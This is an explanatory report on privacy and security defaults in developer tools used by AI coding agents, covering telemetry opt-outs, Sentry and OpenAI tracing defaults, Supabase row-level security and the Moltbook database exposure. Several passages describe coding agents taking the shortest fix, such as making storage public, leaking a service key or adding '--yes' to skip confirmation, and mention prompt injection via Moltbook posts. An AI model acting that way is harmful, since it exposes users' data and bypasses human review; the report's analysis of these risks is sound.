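The number of requests is a poor guide to how much they reveal. Junie packed long lists of events into each of its six requests, while Claude Code sent most events separately, and these consisted largely of identifiers and technical details. The results for opting out of data collection are more useful. The opt-out setting seems to have worked for three agents. Zed reported its first launch before the user had reached the setting. Copilot still contacted telemetry servers after the user had opted out, although at least some of the requests were empty.

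All the agents kept working when their telemetry servers were blocked, which suggests that the data was not necessary for the service. However, blocking led Gemini CLI to attempt over a hundred more requests, and the total volume of attempted telemetry grew about 150-fold, probably because the tool kept retrying.

Turning telemetry off does not keep a user's code private, because all the agents sent prompts to a company's servers, where the language model runs. They usually also sent the whole conversation so far and the contents of files they had read. A traffic capture can show that this data leaves the computer but not whether the company stores it or trains a model on it, so users have to rely on the company's word for that.

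Chaser Systems sells a firewall that blocks this kind of traffic, so it benefits if readers distrust the off switches. But it published its method and samples of the captured data, which others can check. The greater limitation is that the firm tested versions from mid-2025, and the makers have released many since. It also tested only one small project. More recent captures show that such checks are still worth making. Arize's *Is your coding agent uploading all your code?* describes a test of Grok Build CLI in July 2026 by a researcher who publishes as cereblab. The tool exchanged about 192 kilobytes with the model for the task and uploaded 5.1 gigabytes to a separate storage service.

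### Why maintainers want data by default

The best-known argument for opt-out telemetry comes from Russ Cox, who led the Go project's attempt to introduce it. In *Transparent Telemetry for Open-Source Projects*, Cox (2023) argues that bug reports miss problems that users don't recognize as bugs. In 2020, a change to Go accidentally made its Mac version rebuild files that should have been ready for use, so even simple networking programs required Apple's large package of developer tools. When the package was missing, the Mac displayed a message about installing it, which users assumed was normal. Nobody reported the bug, and the team found it almost three years later while investigating something else. A count of how often Go failed to find its ready-made files would have exposed the bug at once, because the failure rate on affected Macs was 100%.

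Surveys have a different weakness, since they can include only a few questions about rare features and nearly everyone would answer no. When the Go team considered removing one such feature, it wanted to know whether anyone still used it. The team kept the feature because a few people objected, without learning how many others used it.

In *The Design of Transparent Telemetry*, Cox (2023) proposed collecting the missing data with as little intrusion as possible. Go's tools would keep weekly totals on the user's computer, such as the number of times a feature was used. Each week, a random draw on each computer would determine whether it sent a report. The report would contain only totals that the Go team had approved in a public process, with no user, device or session identifier. The team would publish every report in full. If a programmer mistakenly added a counter that recorded the names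 of private packages, those names would stay on the user's computer because no approved list would contain them.

The system would be on by default, for which Cox gave two main reasons. First, most people never change a default, so the few who opt in tend to be expert users. Second, makers often treat an opt-in checkbox as permission to collect more than they need, whereas a system that is on by default has to be modest enough that few people will object.

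Cox also argued from statistics that a small sample of reports is enough. To estimate the share of installations that use a feature to within one percentage point, with 99% confidence, the team needs about 2.576² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.01², or roughly 16,600, randomly chosen reports in the hardest case, where the true share is a half. Cox rounds this to 16,000. The number does not grow with the number of users, so each installation can report less often as more take part. With two million installations, each would have a 0.8% chance of reporting in a given week and would report about once every two and a half years.

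### What happened when Go chose opt-in

The proposal met resistance within hours. In the thread that Cox opened on the developers' mailing list with *Go and telemetry* (2023), Jan Mercl agreed with most of the proposal but called opt-out "a non-starter". In Go's public discussion, another participant accepted that the design protected privacy but worried that a future team might care less about it. This person thought opt-in would largely settle the ethical question because users would have given informed consent, and that this benefit might be worth losing nine-tenths of the data's value. On February 24, 2023, sixteen days after publishing the proposal, Cox changed the design to opt-in.

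The Go Blog's *Telemetry in Go 1.23 and beyond* explains that Go's telemetry system, as released, counts events on the user's computer by default but uploads nothing until the user runs `go telemetry on`. The first version appeared in October 2023 in gopls, a program that adds Go support to code editors. About 100 people enabled uploading, according to a passage of the post reprinted in Websoft9's *Telemetry in Go 1.23 and beyond*. Their reports soon led the Go team to a bug, but the team considered 100 participants too few for the measurements it wanted.

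Even if all 100 reported every week and were a random sample of Go users, an estimate could be off by about 13 percentage points in either direction at the same level of confidence. They were not a random sample, since the team thought these users had probably heard about the feature from release notes or a chat channel for Go programmers. More volunteers would reduce the random error but not the difference between people who volunteer and people who don't.

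So Cox was right that opt-in would produce a small sample at first, and probably a skewed one. A small sample can be enough for finding bugs, because a single report may reveal one, but it is much less suitable for estimating how many people use a feature. The case for opt-out collection therefore depends partly on what the maker wants to learn. Most makers say they collect data "to improve the product", which covers both finding bugs and measuring use.

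### A design without code or personal data

Roblox, an online platform for games that its users create, has shown that a toolmaker can learn a lot from very limited data. Greenman, Jeffrey and colleagues (2024) studied how people who write these games deal with type errors, which occur when a program uses, say, text where it needs a number. They did not collect source code, file paths or the text of error messages, because even a function's name could reveal something private. Each record instead contained the time, the size of the code and the number of errors of each kind. A random identifier linked the records within a session but not between sessions. The researchers also did not record when someone published a game, because publication is public and could have revealed whose session it was.

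Roblox's editing software selected 1% of sessions at random for data collection instead of relying on volunteers. Between February and April 2023, the researchers collected over 1.5 million records from more than 340,000 sessions. Sessions without the optional type checks outnumbered those with them by about 100 to 1. A sample of volunteers might have given a quite different impression if people who like to try optional features are also more willing to share data.

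This restraint left the records less detailed, so the researchers could not tell, for example, whether someone had ignored an error or had fixed it and introduced another. But they still answered most of their questions, which makes it harder to justify collecting full commands to learn which features people use. Their design doesn't settle whether makers should ask first, because someone who objects to any collection without consent can still object to this one, though less is at stake.

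Cox's proposal was meant to give users a fair chance to refuse. Notices would have appeared in the release notes and beside the download links, and no computer would have sent anything for at least a week after installation. These measures depend on a person installing the software and seeing the notice. When an agent installs it, the notice may reach nobody, and the week's delay doesn't help a user who doesn't know there is anything to refuse. The delay would also have excluded machines that exist for only a few hours, a loss Cox accepted for the sake of privacy. Since agents often work on such machines, a maker that wants to know how agents use its tools has a reason to drop the delay.

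## Monitoring libraries that send application users' data

Monitoring libraries collect data about the people who use the finished application, such as an online shop's customers, whereas a command-line tool's usage statistics concern the programmer or agent who runs it. The customers rarely know that the library exists. The shop's owner wants some of this data because it helps explain crashes. The data usually goes to the company that makes the library, though, and the library's defaults largely determine how much it sends.

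### How a monitoring library collects data

A monitoring library runs inside the application and can read much of what the application reads. When a shopper places an order, for example, the browser sends a request to the shop's server. The request's headers describe the browser and the connection. Its cookies are small values that the site stored in the browser earlier, often to recognize a logged-in customer. Its body contains what the shopper typed into the form. The server also receives the shopper's IP address. If the order fails, the library sends the error, with as much of the request as its settings allow, to an address given in its setup code.

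For Sentry, a widely used error-monitoring service, this address normally leads to Sentry's servers, and the developer views the errors on Sentry's website. Companies can also run Sentry's software on their own machines and can keep the data there.

Many applications now use a language model too, for example in a chatbot that answers shoppers' questions. Sentry's *OpenAI* explains that the company's library for Node.js (software that runs JavaScript on servers) wraps OpenAI's library by default. Each call to a model then passes through Sentry's code, which can record the prompt and the answer. Sentry's Python library similarly starts its integration for OpenAI's agent-building package automatically if a project includes that package, according to Sentry's *OpenAI Agents for Python*.

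These records are part of tracing, which logs each step a program takes. The developer turns tracing on by choosing what share of requests to record, and Sentry's sample code sets that share to 100%. A coding agent that copies this sample to add crash reports to a chatbot also starts logging shoppers' conversations. The library's version and other settings determine whether the log includes the shoppers' words.

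### A cautious default with permissive examples

Up to version 10, Sentry's JavaScript library had a single switch for personally identifiable information, `sendDefaultPii`, which was off by default. An agent that wrote only the required line inherited a fairly cautious configuration. For AI features, Sentry received full prompts and responses only if the switch was on, according to a June 2025 copy of Sentry's *Data Privacy*. Otherwise, it collected only details such as the model's name and the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model processed.

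However, Sentry's setup wizards and introductory examples turned the switch on, so an agent that copied them got the permissive value. Newer settings have since replaced the switch, but the main setup sample for OpenAI Agents still explicitly turns on the collection of user information. According to Sentry's *Data Collected for Browser JavaScript*, the wizard also turns on the upload of source maps, files that let Sentry translate an application's compressed code back into readable code.

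XcodeBuildMCP helps coding agents build apps for Apple devices, and its code is in Sentry's own GitHub account. In February 2026, after a complaint there, XcodeBuildMCP's *Investigation* confirmed that the tool was sending Sentry much more data than its privacy page described. The tool had `sendDefaultPii` set to true and traced every request. It also reported every error it logged, including ordinary failures in users' own projects, and labeled the reports with details such as the user's name and home folder.

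Part of the problem was a default that depended on another setting. The tool used a Sentry function that monitors agents' requests. Its separate options for recording inputs and outputs both default to the value of `sendDefaultPii`. A programmer who turned on that setting to see IP addresses would also start recording what agents sent to the tool and what it returned.

The maintainers turned the switch off, set both recording options to false and added code to remove sensitive details. File paths in the investigation suggest that the coding agent Codex did at least some of the work, so agents may well find such settings when someone asks them to look. The investigation also found that the tool was sending traces and logs even though Sentry's website showed none. An owner who checked only the website could wrongly conclude that no such data had been sent.

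### The same line in version 11

Version 11 of the JavaScript library replaces the single switch with `dataCollection`, which has a separate setting for each category of data, and collects more data by default. The newest version in February 2026 was 10.38.0, and `dataCollection` first appeared in 10.57.0, so both the option and version 11 came out after that month.

Suppose the shop's setup consists of one line, in which the address identifies the shop's Sentry account:

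`Sentry.init({ dsn: "https://..." })`

The table below shows what this line permits in each version, based on the comparison in Sentry's *From one switch to a control panel*.

| Data | Version 10 | Version 11 |
|---|---|---|
| User information | Off | On |
| Cookies | Off | On |
| Request and response headers | On, with personal data removed | On |
| Request and response bodies | Size only | Contents, cut off if too long |
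| Query parameters (values at the end of a web address) | On | On |
| AI prompts and responses | Off | On |
| Data in database queries | Off | On |
| Local variables (values a function was using when it failed) | On | On |
| Lines of code shown around an error | 7 | 5 |

Suppose a shopper fills in a delivery address and a gift message, and the order fails on the server. With the same line of code, version 10 would send Sentry the length of the submitted form, while version 11 would normally send the address, the message, and the shopper's IP address and cookies.

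Version 11 collects somewhat less than the table allows. In the browser, Sentry receives only two of the request headers by default and no cookies or local variables, so the change mostly affects code that runs on servers. The body setting covers four kinds of body, but the library currently captures only the bodies of incoming requests and the results of one Next.js feature (Next.js is a popular web framework). The default already permits the other kinds, so a later version could start capturing them without a change to the default.

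By default, the user information that the library adds on its own is mainly the IP address. The announcement names user IDs, email addresses and usernames as examples of personal data, but the library does not fill in these fields itself. If the application's code gives Sentry an email address, the library sends it even when user information is off.

To keep roughly the old behavior, the developer has to set eight options. This is a condensed form of the code that Sentry's *Migrate from 10.x to 11.x for Browser JavaScript* provides:

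```javascript
const hide = { deny: ["forwarded", "-ip", "remote-", "via", "-user"] };

Sentry.init({
  dsn: "https://...",
  dataCollection: {
    httpHeaders: hide,
    urlQueryParams: hide,
    httpBodies: [],
    cookies: false,
    userInfo: false,
    databaseQueryData: false,
    genAI: { inputs: false, outputs: false },
    graphQL: { document: false, variables: false },
  },
});
```

Sentry's library blanks out any header or query parameter whose name contains one of the strings in the first line, such as `-ip`.

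### Why Sentry broadened the default

Sentry gives two main reasons for the new defaults. First, the old switch was all or nothing, so a developer who wanted to see AI prompts, for example, had to accept other personal data too. Second, the additional data makes errors easier to understand without manual setup. Knowing which user was affected often explains a confusing error. The new defaults also match what developers were already collecting if they had turned the old switch on.

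The first reason supports separate settings but not broader defaults, since Sentry could have introduced the new option with every category at its old value. The second does support collecting more, and many developers would probably agree with it. But the shopper bears most of the privacy risk of collecting data that benefits the developer.

Sentry was more cautious with Session Replay, a feature that reconstructs what a visitor saw and did on a page. It hides all text and user input by default. Sentry kept Session Replay separate from `dataCollection` to avoid changing how a privacy-sensitive feature behaves. As a result, a replay hides a shopper's gift message, but an error report can include the same message in full if the order fails.

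Sentry was open about the change. It included the full comparison in its announcement, saying it would "rather you read that here than find it in production", and advised developers to check request and response bodies first. Its migration guide includes a prompt for coding agents to preserve the intended data collection. These warnings help only if someone reads them before upgrading.

### What the filters miss

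Sentry treats credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, differently from personal data. The library compares the name of each value with a built-in list of terms, including `auth`, `token`, `password` and `secret`. If the name matches, the library replaces the value with `[Filtered]` before sending the report to Sentry, but still includes the name.

The library can still collect credentials automatically, although the announcement claims it never does. The filter checks names, not contents, so it would miss a password that a shopper accidentally types into a field called `comment`. Sentry acknowledges in its migration guide that the filter is "best effort".

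IP addresses can also get through after user information is turned off. The library no longer adds the address itself, but many websites run behind another server that copies the visitor's address into a header, and the library may send that header. The list at the top of the restoring code is meant to catch such headers. Some information, such as the path of the requested page, has no setting to turn it off. If the path is `/users/1234/details`, Sentry receives the customer's number.

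Sentry has a second filter, which runs on its servers and looks for card numbers, passwords and other common secrets. This filter can reduce what Sentry keeps, but only after the shop has sent the data. In June 2025, Sentry warned that the filter did not cover some of the fields that hold AI prompts.

### Different defaults in Python

Version 3.0 of the Python library made the same change, collecting request bodies, user information and AI conversations by default. It went further by no longer removing sensitive values from local variables unless the developer turns this filter on, according to Sentry's *Migrate from 2.x to 3.x for Python*. A function that checks a login may hold the customer's password in a variable named `password`. If the function crashes, the new default can send that password to Sentry.

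Some versions before 3.0 already supported the new `data_collection` settings. Sentry notes that these versions left out AI prompts unless the developer turned on the old switch or passed in the new settings. A developer who used the new settings only to turn off user information could therefore start sending prompts, unless they turned those off too.

Sentry's libraries for other languages are due to adopt the new option on their own schedules, and their defaults may differ, so an agent can't assume that what it knows about one Sentry library applies to another.

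### Traces that go to OpenAI

The OpenAI Agents SDK is a library for building applications in which language models use tools and hand work to one another. According to OpenAI's *Integrations and observability*, tracing is on by default when such an application runs on a server. The trace includes each model call, each tool call and its output, and each handoff between agents. Developers can inspect the trace on OpenAI's website.

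OpenAI's *Tracing*, the guide to the Python version, explains that the library sends these records to OpenAI in the background every few seconds. The records include the inputs and outputs of models and tools, as well as audio for voice applications. The setting that controls text, `trace_include_sensitive_data`, is true by default, and OpenAI (2025) includes an automated test that checks this default.

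When an application uses OpenAI's models, OpenAI receives the prompts with or without tracing. Tracing adds a detailed record that the developer's colleagues may also be able to read. This record would matter most to organizations that have arranged for OpenAI not to retain their data, but OpenAI doesn't offer tracing to them.

The default matters more when the application uses another company's model. OpenAI's *Configuring the SDK*, which covers the JavaScript version, says that tracing uses the same OpenAI key as the rest of the library. If an agent moves the shop's chatbot to another provider's model but leaves the old key in place and tracing on, shoppers' conversations could keep going to OpenAI. OpenAI's Python guide presents tracing of other companies' models as a free benefit, and some developers will want it, but a shop that switched providers for privacy would not.

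Developers can turn tracing off for the whole application by setting `OPENAI_AGENTS_DISABLE_TRACING=1`, or they can keep tracing on but exclude inputs and outputs from the traces. OpenAI's hosted service for running agents also traces new sessions by default and shows the recorded inputs and outputs of each step, according to a separate OpenAI guide that is also called *Tracing*.

An application can easily inherit defaults from both OpenAI and Sentry. If a Python chatbot uses the OpenAI Agents SDK and version 3 of Sentry's library with tracing on, each conversation can go to OpenAI's trace storage and to Sentry, even if the owner didn't ask for either.

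### Opt-outs that fail silently

People who have turned data collection off usually stop checking for it, so a broken opt-out can go unnoticed for a long time. This can happen when a project upgrades Sentry from version 10 to version 11. A developer may have deliberately set `sendDefaultPii: false` in version 10, but version 11 no longer has that option and collects the broader set of data. Plain JavaScript normally ignores options that a library doesn't recognize, so the setting can remain in the code and do nothing. An agent that learned Sentry from older examples could add the same ineffective setting to a new project.

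The upgrade can also stop a developer's own filters from working. Suppose a function removes private text from records of database queries, which it identifies in version 10 by a field called `op`. Version 11 stores that information elsewhere as `sentry.op`, so the old function still runs but finds no matching records and lets the private text through. Sentry warns that TypeScript, a form of JavaScript with automatic checks, does not catch most changes of this kind. The new default may also collect more query data than before.

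Users of the OpenAI Agents SDK have reported similar problems. In *trace_include_sensitive_data=False does not apply to agents as tools*, panilya had kept tracing on but set the library to leave out inputs and outputs. When one agent used another as a tool, the trace still showed the inner agent's instructions, input and output, probably because the inner agent starts a separate run that uses the default settings instead of the outer run's.

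An environment variable that OpenAI added in August 2025 should help when code doesn't explicitly set whether to include sensitive data, because the library then uses the variable's value. If someone misspells that value, the library leaves sensitive data out. But if they misspell the variable's name, the library doesn't find it and falls back on true, which includes the data. An explicit setting in the code overrides the variable, so a copied example with the value true can override an opt-out that the owner set for the whole server.

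In *Sensitive data in logs*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that turning off tracing worked as expected, but conversations still appeared under "Logs" on OpenAI's website. The user had also found `OPENAI_AGENTS_DONT_LOG_MODEL_DATA`, but despite its name, this was probably the wrong setting. Judging by OpenAI's documentation, it controls the library's debugging messages, not the records that OpenAI keeps of requests to its models.

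### Task Master's anonymous telemetry

Task Master turns a description of a software product into a list of tasks for coding agents. In December 2025, its developers began using Sentry to collect data about the people who run the tool. According to the release notes, *task-master-ai@0.37.0*, all AI operations now automatically record prompts and responses. This change is listed under "Patch Changes", a heading normally used for small fixes, below several longer entries about new features. The data goes to Task Master's Sentry account unless a user sets `anonymousTelemetry` to false.

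A user complained on GitHub that Task Master recorded full prompts and responses by default and that the opt-out could fail silently. The code supports both points. Task Master sets `sendDefaultPii` to true, traces every request and explicitly turns on recording of inputs and outputs. Everyone who installs Task Master inherits these settings, which override Sentry's cautious version 10 defaults.

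The developers did take some care over privacy. The code converts the path of a project's folder to a short scrambled value before sending it, so the report does not reveal the path. But calling the data "anonymous" is as misleading here as it was for Vercel's plugin, because prompts to a planning tool are likely to describe the product in detail, including its name and unreleased features.

When Task Master starts, it checks a configuration file for the user's telemetry preference. If the preference is false, it prints a message that telemetry is off and leaves it off. If an error occurs during the check, the code ignores the error and turns telemetry on. According to a comment in the code, this lets telemetry work during initial setup, when the file may not exist yet. The code also hides configuration warnings during the check, so if an error caused a user's opt-out to be ignored, the only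 sign would be that the usual message was missing.

A fail-safe design would treat a failed lookup as a refusal, though it would lose some reports from people setting up the tool for the first time. The opt-out also applies only to people who keep their tasks on their own computers, because users of Hamster, the connected online service, do not have the configuration file that the code checks.

Task Master does not appear to have narrowed the collection since. None of the changes listed in its *task-master-ai* for versions 0.39.0 to 0.43.1 concerns telemetry. XcodeBuildMCP's maintainers received a similar complaint, confirmed the problem and published what they had changed.

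### Facebook's library in Android apps

*How Apps on Android Share Data with Facebook* (Privacy International, 2018) showed how widely one library's default can spread, years before coding agents became common. Between August and December 2018, Privacy International intercepted the traffic of 34 popular Android apps, each with 10 million to 500 million installations. At least 61% of them contacted Facebook as soon as someone opened the app, even if the person was logged out of Facebook or had never had an account.

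The apps contained Facebook's SDK, which developers used for features such as logins, advertising and usage statistics. By default, the SDK notified Facebook when the app started and sent the phone's advertising identifier. Because the identifier was the same in every app, Facebook could have linked one person's use of a prayer app, a period tracker and a job-search app, which together reveal a lot about that person. Some apps sent more than the default data, such as the travel app Kayak, which sent details of people's flight searches.

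The sample was small and Privacy International chose the apps, so the 61% is not an estimate for all Android apps. But these were major products with professional developers, and most of them sent data at launch, before the user could agree to anything.

Facebook had already changed the SDK by then. In June 2018, about a month after the European Union's new data-protection law took effect, it gave developers a way to delay automatic collection until users consented. Immediate collection remained the default, so each developer had to install a recent version and use the new option. Most of the apps in the sample were still sending data months later. When Privacy International retested the apps in early 2019, after the publicity, several had stopped contacting Facebook at launch, but others, including Yelp and Duolingo, had not.

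## Default access to databases, secrets and hosted apps

Strangers can also access customers' data when no library sends it anywhere. To build an application, an agent usually creates a database, stores passwords and publishes the application on the web. Each step has a default that determines who else has access.

### Grants and Row Level Security

Many agent-built applications keep their data in Supabase, a database hosting service. Lovable relies on it heavily, and Bolt and several other coding tools often choose it, according to OpenSourceMalware. *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* (Knight, 2026) reports that agents create 60% of Supabase's new databases.

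A traditional website keeps its database behind a server, which holds the database password and controls what each visitor may see. With Supabase, a visitor's browser can query the database directly through the Data API, using a key that identifies the project. Anyone can copy this key from the page's code, so it can't keep anyone out, and the database itself has to check what each visitor may do. OpenSourceMalware considers whether the browser reaches the database directly or through a server the biggest structural difference in security between agent-built applications. With direct access, an agent can expose data just by failing to add an access check, whereas with a server in between it would have to actively skip the check.

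According to Supabase's *Securing your API*, the database checks access in two layers. Each request runs under a role, `anon` for visitors who haven't logged in and `authenticated` for those who have. A role needs a grant to read or change a table. Row Level Security (RLS) then limits which rows the role may read or change, using conditions called policies. A policy for an online shop's orders might be `auth.uid() = user_id`, which requires the visitor's ID to match the ID stored with the order.

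The table below shows who could read the shop's orders in each case, assuming that the grant and the policy cover both roles.

| Read grant | RLS | Policy | Stranger with the public key sees | Logged-in shopper sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | On or off | Any | Nothing | Nothing |
| Yes | Off | None | All orders | All orders |
| Yes | Off | Own orders only | All orders | All orders |
| Yes | On | None | Nothing | Nothing |
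| Yes | On | Own orders only | Nothing | Their own orders |
| Yes | On | Any logged-in user | Nothing | All orders |
| Yes | On | Everyone | All orders | All orders |

Even a strict policy has no effect until someone turns on row-level security (RLS) for that table. A loose policy can make RLS nearly useless even when it is on. OpenSourceMalware reports that Lovable and Bolt frequently leave RLS off or write policies that admit everyone or any logged-in user. An owner who asks for logged-in customers to see their orders may get a policy that lets every customer see everyone else's orders too.

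A table can block unauthorized reads and still allow unauthorized changes, because changing data requires its own grants and policies. Abbi Labs' *Supabase RLS policy checker* warns that an outside scanner can safely test only whether it can read a table. To find a bad write rule, someone has to inspect the policies themselves. Naryzhnykh (2026), who takes over applications that people have made with Lovable, Bolt or v0, presents a database query for this purpose in *One query to audit the PostgreSQL row-level security an AI app builder*.

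Supabase projects also have a secret key for a role called `service_role`, which bypasses RLS, so the key belongs only on a server. OpenSourceMalware describes agents that use the key to get an administrative task working and put it in code that reaches the browser. Anyone who finds it there can bypass the shop's policies, however strict they are.

### Tables made in the dashboard and tables made by SQL

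Until 2026, Supabase automatically gave both public roles permission to read, add, change and delete rows in every new table in the standard part of the database. Row-level security (RLS) was therefore the only protection, and whether it was on by default depended on how someone created the table.

Supabase turned RLS on for tables created in the dashboard, its website for managing a project, but left it off for tables created with commands in SQL, the standard database language. Coding agents normally write SQL, so they usually got the less safe default. An agent that forgot about access would run a command such as `create table orders (...)`, which doesn't mention access, and open the table to everyone. A person who forgot about access while creating the same table in the dashboard would have a table that no visitor could read.

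Supabase had tried to close this gap. In a January review of its security work, Supabase (2026) describes a one-click option that turns on RLS for every new table, whatever tool creates it. The dashboard labels tables that lack RLS, and Supabase emails their owners. Agents can also run Supabase's security checks. But the one-click option only helps owners who know to choose it, and those who most need it have probably never heard of RLS.

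Specialists at OpenSourceMalware had understood from Supabase that RLS was on by default for new tables, but a pop-up in Supabase made them doubt this in April 2026. The difference between dashboard and SQL tables may explain the confusion, since Supabase promises RLS in its guide only for tables created in the dashboard.

### The Moltbook exposure

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that became popular in early 2026. Its founder wrote on X, "I didn't write a single line of code for @moltbook," and credited AI with turning a technical vision into reality.

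On January 31, 2026, researchers from the security company Wiz contacted Moltbook about a serious flaw. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, they had browsed the site as ordinary visitors and found the address of its Supabase project and the public key in the page's code, where both normally appear. They used the key to request the names and access keys of a few agents. The database returned the access keys, when it should have refused the request or returned an empty list.

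The researchers didn't know what other tables existed, so they asked for tables with invented names, and the error messages suggested real ones. They also used GraphQL, a query system that can list a database's structure. Together, these methods uncovered about 4.75 million exposed records, including the following:

| Data | Amount | What it revealed or allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' access keys | 1.5 million | Control of any agent's account |
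| Records of agents' owners | Over 17,000 | Personal information, including email addresses |
| Sign-ups for a planned product | 29,631 | More email addresses |
| Private conversations between agents | 4,060 | Messages, some with keys for OpenAI and other services |

In the database, Moltbook's 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents per person. Wiz reports that 35,000 email addresses were exposed. That is fewer than the owners and sign-ups combined, probably because many of the owners' records had no address.

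Visitors could change data as well as read it. Wiz replaced the title and text of a live post without logging in. An attacker could have used the same access for prompt injection against the thousands of agents that read Moltbook's posts.

Moltbook repaired the database in four rounds overnight, less than three hours in all:

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22:06 | Wiz reports that anyone can read the agents table |
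| 23:29 | Moltbook secures the tables of agents, owners and site administrators |
| 00:13 | Moltbook secures private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
| 00:31 | Wiz finds that visitors can still edit posts |
| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks editing |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds three more open tables, including the sign-ups |
| 01:00 | Moltbook secures all remaining tables |

The team responded quickly, but it restricted access to exposed tables only as people found them, so it kept missing some. Denying access by default would have protected every table from the start, including any the team had overlooked. Wiz doesn't report any malicious use of the flaw, but another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, discovered it independently, so it was not hard to find.

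### What the coding agent did at Moltbook

Given the founder's statement, an AI tool very likely wrote the code that used the database. Wiz traces the exposure to a single Supabase setting, but doesn't identify the AI tool or explain how the tables were created, so it is unclear whether an agent inherited the open access from a default or somebody chose it.

The agent most likely never set any access rules. At the time, creating tables in SQL without such rules would have left the whole database open to reading and writing, which is what Wiz found. If the agent had written poor policies for each table, some tables would probably have been better protected than others.

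But other explanations fit too. The agent may have turned RLS off because it was blocking a request, or the founder may have done so on someone's advice. The agent may also have recommended RLS without the founder acting on it. By then, Supabase was emailing the owners of projects with unprotected tables, so the founder had probably received a warning. If so, the email wasn't enough, perhaps because the founder had never worked with the database directly and didn't realize what the warning meant.

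### A precedent from 2021

People made much the same mistake before coding agents were common. In August 2021, the security firm UpGuard reported that 47 organizations, including American Airlines and Microsoft, had exposed 38 million records through Power Apps, Microsoft's product for building websites and business applications with little code. The organizations had made lists of data available through a web interface without turning on "table permissions", which were off by default.

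Microsoft first told UpGuard that the product was working as designed, but later turned table permissions on by default for new sites. Many of the affected organizations had professional technical staff, so Moltbook's exposure is weak evidence that an agent is more careless than a person. But agents let many more people create databases, including people who would never have tried to do it by hand.

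### Supabase's change to explicit grants

On April 28, 2026, Supabase announced that it would stop granting access to new tables automatically (Supabase, 2026). The company said it was doing this because agents, scripts and AI platforms now create tables, often without human review. When the company started, it said, a person would review each change and turn on row-level security (RLS) for new tables.

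Under the new default, an agent that wants shoppers to see their own orders has to write something like this after creating the table:

```sql
grant select on public.orders to authenticated;

alter table public.orders enable row level security;

create policy "own orders" on public.orders
  for select to authenticated
  using (auth.uid() = user_id);
```

If the agent does none of this, nobody can read the orders through the Data API. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. The grant also appears in the code change, where a reviewer can see which role gets access.

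When an application requests a table without the necessary grant, it gets a "permission denied" error (42501) and a hint containing the missing command. Supabase expects agents to use this hint to correct their mistakes. That should work well for getting the application running, because the agent doesn't need to know about the new default beforehand.

The hint is less helpful for deciding who should have access. Supabase's example, `GRANT SELECT ON public.your_table TO anon`, lets visitors who haven't logged in read the table. If the shop's page requests orders before the shopper logs in, an agent might run this command when it should fix the page. If the agent adds only the grant, the orders become public, because RLS is still off by default for tables created with SQL. Supabase tells developers to treat the grant, RLS and the policies as a unit, but its sample hint includes only the grant.

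OpenSourceMalware describes agents that respond to other errors in the same way, by applying the shortest fix that gets the feature working and leaving it in the finished product. For example, Supabase's file storage is private by default, but agents make it public when adding image uploads because private storage takes more code. A safe default doesn't help if the agent overrides it, but to do so the agent has to write a command that grants access, which a reviewer can notice.

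Agents could also misread the error code. According to Supabase's *Database API 42501 errors*, the same code appears when RLS blocks someone from adding or changing a row. The role may already have its grant, so adding another wouldn't help, and an agent might then turn RLS off. When RLS blocks a read, the query may return an empty list instead of an error, and an agent could mistake that for a table without data.

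The new default doesn't restrict functions, small programs in a Supabase database that visitors can run through the Data API. Every role can still run new functions after an owner turns off automatic access to tables, because that permission comes from a broader default in the database software. RLS doesn't apply to functions, and some of them run with their creator's permissions, so they can return rows that the visitor couldn't read directly. Owners have to use a separate command to restrict who can run them.

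### Related changes at Supabase

Supabase changed several other defaults in 2026. Since the spring, people with only the public key can no longer download the full description of a project's tables. The company also announced that GraphQL would be off by default in new projects. These changes would have made it harder for Wiz to map Moltbook's tables, but anyone who guessed a table's name could still have read that table.

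Supabase also changed agents' own access to the database. In version 2 of its command-line tool, a command that didn't specify a database could reach the live one, and many changes to hosted projects needed no confirmation. Version 3, released on November 2, works with a copy on the developer's computer unless the command specifies otherwise, according to Releasebot's *Supabase Release Notes*. It requires confirmation before changing a hosted project, and the default answer is no. If nobody is there to answer, the command fails unless it includes `--yes`. An agent working alone can add `--yes` itself, so the requirement mainly prevents accidents and doesn't guarantee that a person has approved the change.

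### Whether the October 30 step took place

Supabase planned to offer explicit grants as an option for new projects from April 28, make them the default for new projects from May 30, and extend that default to existing projects on October 30.

Supabase appears to have gone ahead with the stage for new projects. A June 10 change to its command-line tool, recorded by Coveralls (2026), turned off automatic access in local projects to match "the new cloud default".

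It is unclear whether the final stage happened. Firerun's *Supabase Cuts Default Data API Access on All Projects Oct. 30* (2026) reported on October 20 that it was still scheduled. But a November 11 copy of Supabase's security guide still lists automatic grants for new tables in existing projects and describes the change as under way. Releasebot's collection of Supabase announcements, last updated on November 13, includes no notice that the final stage had taken effect or been postponed. On November 1, Abbi Labs referred to "Supabase's 30 October 2026 change" as though it were in force, but may have relied on the announced date.

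A coding agent can therefore get different results from the same SQL in different projects. Supabase's page on error 42501 still describes the old grants as the default, so reading the documentation may not show which default a project uses. The security guide includes a query that shows this by listing the permissions new tables in a particular project will receive. If it returns no rows, new tables are closed.

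Even if Supabase completed the final stage on time, the change applied only to new tables. Existing tables keep their grants, so a project with tables as open as Moltbook's would stay open until someone fixed them.

### Hosted apps that are public unless someone changes a setting

Even if a database is secure, the application that uses it can show all of its data to anyone who visits. Many coding platforms also host the applications they build, and the owner may have to choose who can open them.

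The Israeli security firm Red Access found about 380,000 publicly reachable assets built with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data*. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data. The researchers said some of the tools made applications public unless users changed the setting. Google and other search engines had indexed many of these applications, so people could find them without knowing the address.

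Axios checked several of the applications itself. One listed a health company's active clinical trials in the UK, another showed a Brazilian bank's internal finances, and a third held a cabinet supplier's unedited conversations with customers. Red Access also described a hospital application with summaries of doctor-patient conversations.

The platforms objected to the finding and to how Red Access reported it. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said the firm had given Replit only 24 hours' notice and no list of affected users. Lovable and Base44 said they had not received the web addresses they would need for an investigation. Base44 added that the owners of two of the applications had deliberately made them public, and that a public application is no more evidence of a breach than any other public web page. Masad said Replit's users choose whether an application is public and can change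 the setting with one click. Netlify did not comment.

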